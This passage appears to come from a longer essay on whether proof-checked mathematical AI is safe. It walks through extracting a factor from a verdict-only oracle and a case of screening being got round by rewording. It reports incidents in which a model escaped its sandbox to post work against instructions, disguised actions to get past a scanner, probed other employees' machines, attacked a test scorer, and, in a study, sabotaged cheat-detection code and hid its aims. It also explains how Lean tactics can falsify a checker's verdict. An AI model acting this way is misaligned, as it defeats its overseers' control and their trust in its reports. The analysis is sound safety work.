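Alice's provability oracle destroys every proof and returns only a verdict, so it would destroy 83 and 97 too. But a user could recover them by asking more questions. The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from any published design.

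If a number is composite, its smallest factor above 1 is no larger than its square root. The square root of 8051 is just under 90, so the factor must be one of the 88 numbers from 2 to 89. The user asks whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and *k*, and chooses each *k* to halve the remaining range:

| *k* | 45 | 67 | 78 | 84 | 81 | 83 | 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factor between 2 and *k*? | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

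There is a factor up to 83 but none up to 82, so 83 is a factor. Seven questions are always enough for 88 candidates, because 2⁷ is 128. An RSA number of 2,048 bits normally has two prime factors of 1,024 bits each, so finding one this way takes roughly a thousand questions.

Castryck and Decru recovered SIKE keys in a similar way, by turning a test of partial guesses into a search for the whole secret. Christiano's method for recovering a proof one symbol at a time also works like this, but it fails if the AI withholds proofs. Withholding is less of a problem in factoring, because the user can ask the oracle to prove either that there is a factor in the range or that there is none. A system that knows the complete factorisation can give a short proof of whichever is true, so if neither proof arrives, the user knows that something is wrong. The user can also check the final answer by dividing.

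Limiting the number of questions does give some protection. Suppose someone could find a factor with the help of 20 answers. Without the oracle, they could run the same method on each of the million or so possible sequences of answers and check each result by division. So 20 answers can make the search at most about a million times faster, which is far too small a speedup to break a 2,048-bit key. But if the oracle answers one question a day, a user who asks every day will have the factor in less than three years.

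### Steering by the system and misuse by people

Restricting a mathematics-only system's output limits how much it could steer its users, but does not prevent people from using a correct answer to do harm. When Alice's oracle answers questions about the factors of 8051, the system has almost no influence over the answers, but the user still gets the factor.

Better checking can help someone who wants to do harm. A code-breaker needs correct answers as much as a mathematician does, and would waste time on a prover that sometimes makes mistakes. Comparator, a second kernel and a carefully reviewed statement would all make the prover more useful to the code-breaker.

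The safety argument was designed for an untrusted machine operated by people with good intentions. If the machine is harmless but one of its operators has bad intentions, premises 1 to 4 can all hold and someone could still read a bank's messages.

### Screening questions and delaying answers

The operators could screen the questions, refusing to look for factors of large numbers or to answer anything that mentions a known encryption scheme. This would stop careless or unskilled users, but others could reword the question. For example, they could describe a circuit that multiplies two numbers and ask whether any pair of inputs above 1 makes it output 8051. A chip designer looking for a fault asks the same kind of question, and checking circuits was among the best uses for a box that returns only verdicts. Screening the people who ask would probably be easier than recognising a bank's key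 inside a circuit.

No screening would have caught Kani's theorem, since the scheme it helped to break did not exist for another 14 years.

The operators could instead delay publication until the people affected have had time to respond. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a case where this worked. In about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000, Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering. The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a small version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published in late July. Keyfactor reports that the designers then withdrew the scheme.

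Nobody had deployed HAWK, so a few weeks' notice was enough. Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do if an AI finds an attack on a system that people already rely on. Replacing such a system could take years, and other people may find the same attack in the meantime. Castryck and Decru, for example, learned just before they posted their paper that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were working on related ideas.

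A delay can also cause trouble. Anthropic shared its lattice results with several cryptographers two weeks before publication. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that an unexplained link then set off fears that AI had broken the encryption used by banks and messaging apps. Nadim Kobeissi, who had criticised the verification of libcrux, had an advance copy. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes him asking why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", and why it was left to people like him to reassure the public.

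Machine-checked proofs could make delays shorter and leaks less likely. Claude took about a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. With a formal proof, a few people could have confirmed the mathematics much sooner, without showing it to many reviewers.

### Most mathematics is harmless

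The best reply is that some theorems do have harmful uses, but very few. A new proof about sphere packing, for example, gives nobody a reason for fear. When a theorem does threaten an encryption scheme, defenders learn from it too. SIKE is good evidence for this, because the attack came before NIST could standardize the scheme. Jao, who helped invent SIKE's predecessor, told Quanta Magazine that "at least it got broken now".

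Mathematics also helps defenders directly. CIRG reports that some of Anthropic's other lattice results strengthen the case for schemes based on *unstructured* lattices, which are less efficient than ML-KEM but may give attackers less to exploit. CIRG also recommends two measures that reduce the damage a single theorem can do: combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that people can quickly replace any one scheme.

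This is a persuasive case for building mathematical AI, but it is a weaker claim than premise 5. If *most* theorems are harmless, it follows only that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, and that depends on who asks the questions and who sees the answers first. The proportion of harmless theorems in mathematics as a whole is also a poor guide to what people will ask for, because someone who wants to read other people's messages will look for theorems that help them do it.

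Defenders also gain much less if the discovery comes late. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE, NIST could remove it from the list of candidates. If people had already relied on SIKE for ten years, switching to another scheme would have protected only new messages, and anyone who had recorded the old ones could have read them.

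## OpenAI's long-horizon model: what a valid proof says about the system that wrote it

The danger to SIKE came from a theorem that anyone could read. Premise 4 of the safety argument is that the system affects the world only through its output. If true, this rules out harm by any other route, but proof checkers don't test it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model that had settled a famous geometry problem had also bypassed the restrictions on its computer and posted its work on a public website against instructions.

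### What the premise requires

For the output to be a system's only effect, several things have to be true:

- The system has no other connection to the world, during training as well as afterwards.
- Checking the output does nothing except produce a verdict.
- Nobody later uses the same model for other work.

Alice's sealed chamber on the Moon is an attempt to cut every other connection. Later use is easier to overlook because it depends on people's decisions, not on how they built the machine. A trained model is a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A company could keep one copy in a sealed room to prove theorems and sell another as an assistant that reads email and writes code. The checker would examine every proof from the sealed copy but nothing the assistant did. Training a second model on the proofs is also a later use, since the proofs then help shape a system that may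 have many other connections.

### What the model did

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. The model is general-purpose and designed to work on its own for very long periods. Two months after the announcement, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described what else had happened while staff were using the model internally.

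The public posting happened during the NanoGPT speedrun, a machine-learning task in which competitors try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a real improvement. It had been told to report results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but under the speedrun's rules, competitors submit their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those rules. It was working in a sandbox meant to block outside access, and it spent about an hour finding a weakness that let it through. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

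OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen it, and it changed what both people and a rival's model did next. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task.

In a second case, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and it tried to get them. An automated scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised what it was doing to get past the scanner. It stated this purpose openly, both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say what subject the problem was in, and it doesn't connect any of the incidents with mathematics.

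OpenAI stopped internal use of the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Staff then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model, for no good reason, explored other machines belonging to its user and tried unsuccessfully to get into some belonging to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

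Monitoring seems a sensible response, but it gives much weaker assurance than a kernel. A kernel applies fixed rules to a finished proof, whereas the monitor has to judge whether a long series of actions is leading to something the user wouldn't approve of. Nobody has formally defined what that covers, and OpenAI's own replay showed that the monitor misses some cases. OpenAI is also the only source for how well it works.

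None of this affected the geometry proof. Mathematicians had checked it before the announcement, and Alexeev's Lean version later confirmed it from the axioms. But verifying every line of the proof would not have shown whether the model that wrote it would stay inside a sandbox.

### What a hard proof is evidence of

A valid proof shows that the system that wrote it was able to find it. Whether that is reassuring depends on which kinds of system find hard proofs.

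Take an invented example in which one model in five tends to work round restrictions. If such models are no better or worse at mathematics than the rest, then seeing a model prove a hard theorem leaves the chance that it is one of them at 20%. But suppose they also persist longer with mathematics, and prove the theorem 30% of the time when the others manage 10%. The chance that a successful prover is one of the troublesome models is then

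(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 43%.

There is some reason to take the second version seriously. OpenAI attributes both the model's successes and its unwanted actions to persistence, which makes it useful on open-ended problems but also gives it more opportunities to do things nobody wants. One model is weak evidence for a general rule, and developers can try to train for persistence and restraint together, as OpenAI did after the pause. Still, a difficult proof is not evidence that a system behaves well, and it may be slight evidence that it behaves badly.

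### Which systems proved the theorems of 2026

The incidents would matter less to the safety argument if mathematicians could get equally good results from systems confined to mathematics. But according to the developers, general models produced most of the strongest results of 2026.

When OpenAI (2026) announced the geometry result, it stressed that the model was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search for proofs. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, found the results and then formalised the arguments in Lean. Finding all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charged for its model Sol. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems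 solved by its unreleased model* reports that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released later also came from an unreleased frontier model.

Claude, which wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is a general-purpose model, like OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) credits another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, with helping to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse.

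The system that produced the Navier–Stokes result did much more than output proofs. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents (copies of a model working at the same time), which could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and message one another. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to pick out the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to other groups. The agents took about 88 hours and, on this problem alone, sent 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising the solution.

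Lean checked the result of those last 17 hours. For everything before that, OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation, as it does when testing any of its frontier models. A saved copy of the internet is a good precaution because agents can read it but can't post anything. But a sandbox that is good enough for one agent may not be good enough for thousands, because isolation has to hold for every one of them. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63%. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's account mentions no escape during the project.

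Narrower systems have also produced new mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver, which works in Lean, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition and proved Fel's conjecture, an open research problem in algebra. It also reports that AxiomProver and Harmonic's Aristotle have both formalised solutions to open Erdős problems. However, Aristotle includes a component that reasons in ordinary language, and it needed GPT-5.2 Pro's help with Problem 728, so the line between narrow provers and general systems is not sharp.

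The companies are also describing their own products. OpenAI has a commercial reason to present its models as general, and outsiders can't see how much mathematics went into the training. But premise 4 is about what a system can do, and the Navier–Stokes agents could run code and read web pages however they were trained.

### AlphaProof's one kind of action

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof comes much closer to a mathematics-only system. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network with 3 billion parameters that takes an unfinished Lean proof, suggests tactics to try next, and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean, checks what is left to prove after each one, and concentrates on the branches that look promising. The system loses one point for every tactic it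 uses, so training favours short proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry system, it achieved a silver-medal score.

While AlphaProof is working on a proof, it can only propose tactics. It has no web browser to misuse and no instructions about where to post its results. However, Hubert and colleagues first trained its network on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, and a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, wrote the roughly 80 million formal statements it practised on. This training doesn't connect AlphaProof to the outside world, but it does give the network some knowledge of programming. That knowledge matters if anyone lets AlphaProof write programs, and a Lean tactic can be a program.

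### Checking a proof can run its author's code

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Authors can write their own tactics, which the elaborator runs while it builds the proof. The Lean Language Reference warns that tactics and similar code can perform arbitrary actions. A Lean file could therefore delete the reader's documents or contact another machine over a network before the kernel checks the proof.

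If the file takes control of the computer, it can also change what the checker reports, so according to the Reference, any later check on that computer is meaningless. Premises 2 and 4 are less independent than they look, because a proof that takes control during compilation can make the checker report a false verdict even if the kernel has no fault.

This is why Kevin Buzzard used a sandbox for Sol's class field theory, as he explains on his Xena Project blog. He could check the much shorter counterexample to Grothendieck's question for harmful code before compiling it, but nobody can do that with a million lines. Buzzard had no particular reason to suspect either model, and the precaution took little effort.

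OpenAI's model got through a sandbox in an hour, but escaping one through a proof file is harder. The model could try something, see what happened and try again. Unless a file contains a program that can do the same, the system that wrote it has to plan the escape in advance for a computer it has never seen. The difference shrinks if the system can submit thousands of files and read the error messages, which is roughly what happens when a prover trains against Lean.

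It is safer to give the kernel only the exported low-level proof, as Comparator does, because the kernel reads it as plain data and never executes it. Lean's compiled files are a poor substitute because lean4checker, which reruns the kernel on them, does not validate their format, so an attacker could submit a corrupted one. An attacker can still use plain data to exploit a fault in the program that reads it, as the faulty memory counter in Lean's runtime showed, so that program should be small and simple.

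A system that is rewarded for passing a checker may also target the checker itself. In a separate incident in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' efforts seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked. The test didn't involve proofs, but developers who train a prover on Lean's verdicts should assume that the software that produces those verdicts needs protection from the prover as well as from bad proofs.

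### Whether learned cheating spreads

DeepSeek's small prover learned a trick that made Lean's front end accept unfinished proofs. This kind of cheating would be a problem only for mathematicians if it were confined to mathematics. It becomes a safety problem if a model that learns to cheat in training also behaves worse on other tasks, and people then use it for those tasks.

The best-known evidence comes from a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that had been used to train Claude and that they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began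 to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour, including deception and cooperation with people with malicious aims.

When the researchers asked the model to work on software for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained in longer tasks with tools. The researchers got better results by simply telling the model, in its training instructions, that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

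The tasks were programming, not proofs, and the researchers deliberately made cheating easy to learn. The result may not apply to provers, because the effect of giving permission suggests that the model's association of the trick with bad conduct is what spreads. A model that has read about cheating on tests may well make that association, but a small prover that discovers by trial and error that an odd combination of tactics gets accepted may not. Testing this would require running the same experiment with a faulty proof checker.

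If AlphaProof acquired bad habits of this sort, it could still only propose tactics. A general model has many more ways to act on them, and its mathematical training is not separate from the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports that, according to OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, the reinforcement learning system behind the company's gold-medal olympiad result in 2025 also helped to train ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its users. Sharing a training system does not mean the models share bad habits, but it makes it harder to treat a fault in the scoring of proofs as a matter for the mathematics team alone.

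### When a system's aims would matter little

Premise 4 can still hold for a system built to satisfy it. For example, a prover like AlphaProof could run on a computer with no network connection, limited to a fixed list of tactics that can't run other code. It would send out finished proofs as plain data, a small kernel on another machine would check them, and its owners would never use the neural network for anything else. A hostile prover could still withhold proofs or choose which valid proof to give, but it could not post to a website or search a colleague's computer. People would have little need to find out its aims, which is a great advantage because nobody knows how to read a neural network's aims reliably. OpenAI's incidents don't count against such a design, because they involved a general model with tools.

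The developers of a mathematics-only AI would still have to show that the real system matches its description. They would need to test its isolation against attackers at least as capable as the prover. OpenAI's sandbox had held against earlier models, but that turned out to be poor evidence that it would hold against a more persistent one. The developers would also need a complete list of what leaves the machine, including error messages, logs and the time each answer takes. If an engineer reads failed proof attempts to find out what went wrong, those attempts become another channel out of the machine, even though the kernel lets no unproved statement through.

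How the model will be used later is the hardest part to establish, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made. A developer could make a promise to use the model only for mathematics more credible by deleting it when the work is done, or by training it so narrowly that it has little use for anything else.

If a general model were put in the same sealed room, its proofs would be just as trustworthy, and its aims would matter just as little while it stayed there. But companies build general models to do many kinds of work. OpenAI presented the geometry result as evidence of abilities that would also be useful in biology, engineering, medicine and AI research. Proofs from the sealed copy would give no reason to trust the copies doing that work.

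So the defence depends partly on how good narrow provers become. If they can prove most of what mathematicians ask for, mathematicians lose little by using a sealed one. Otherwise, using a sealed prover will mean giving up results that a general model could find for a few hundred dollars each, and many mathematicians will probably use the general model and rely on its developer's monitoring instead.
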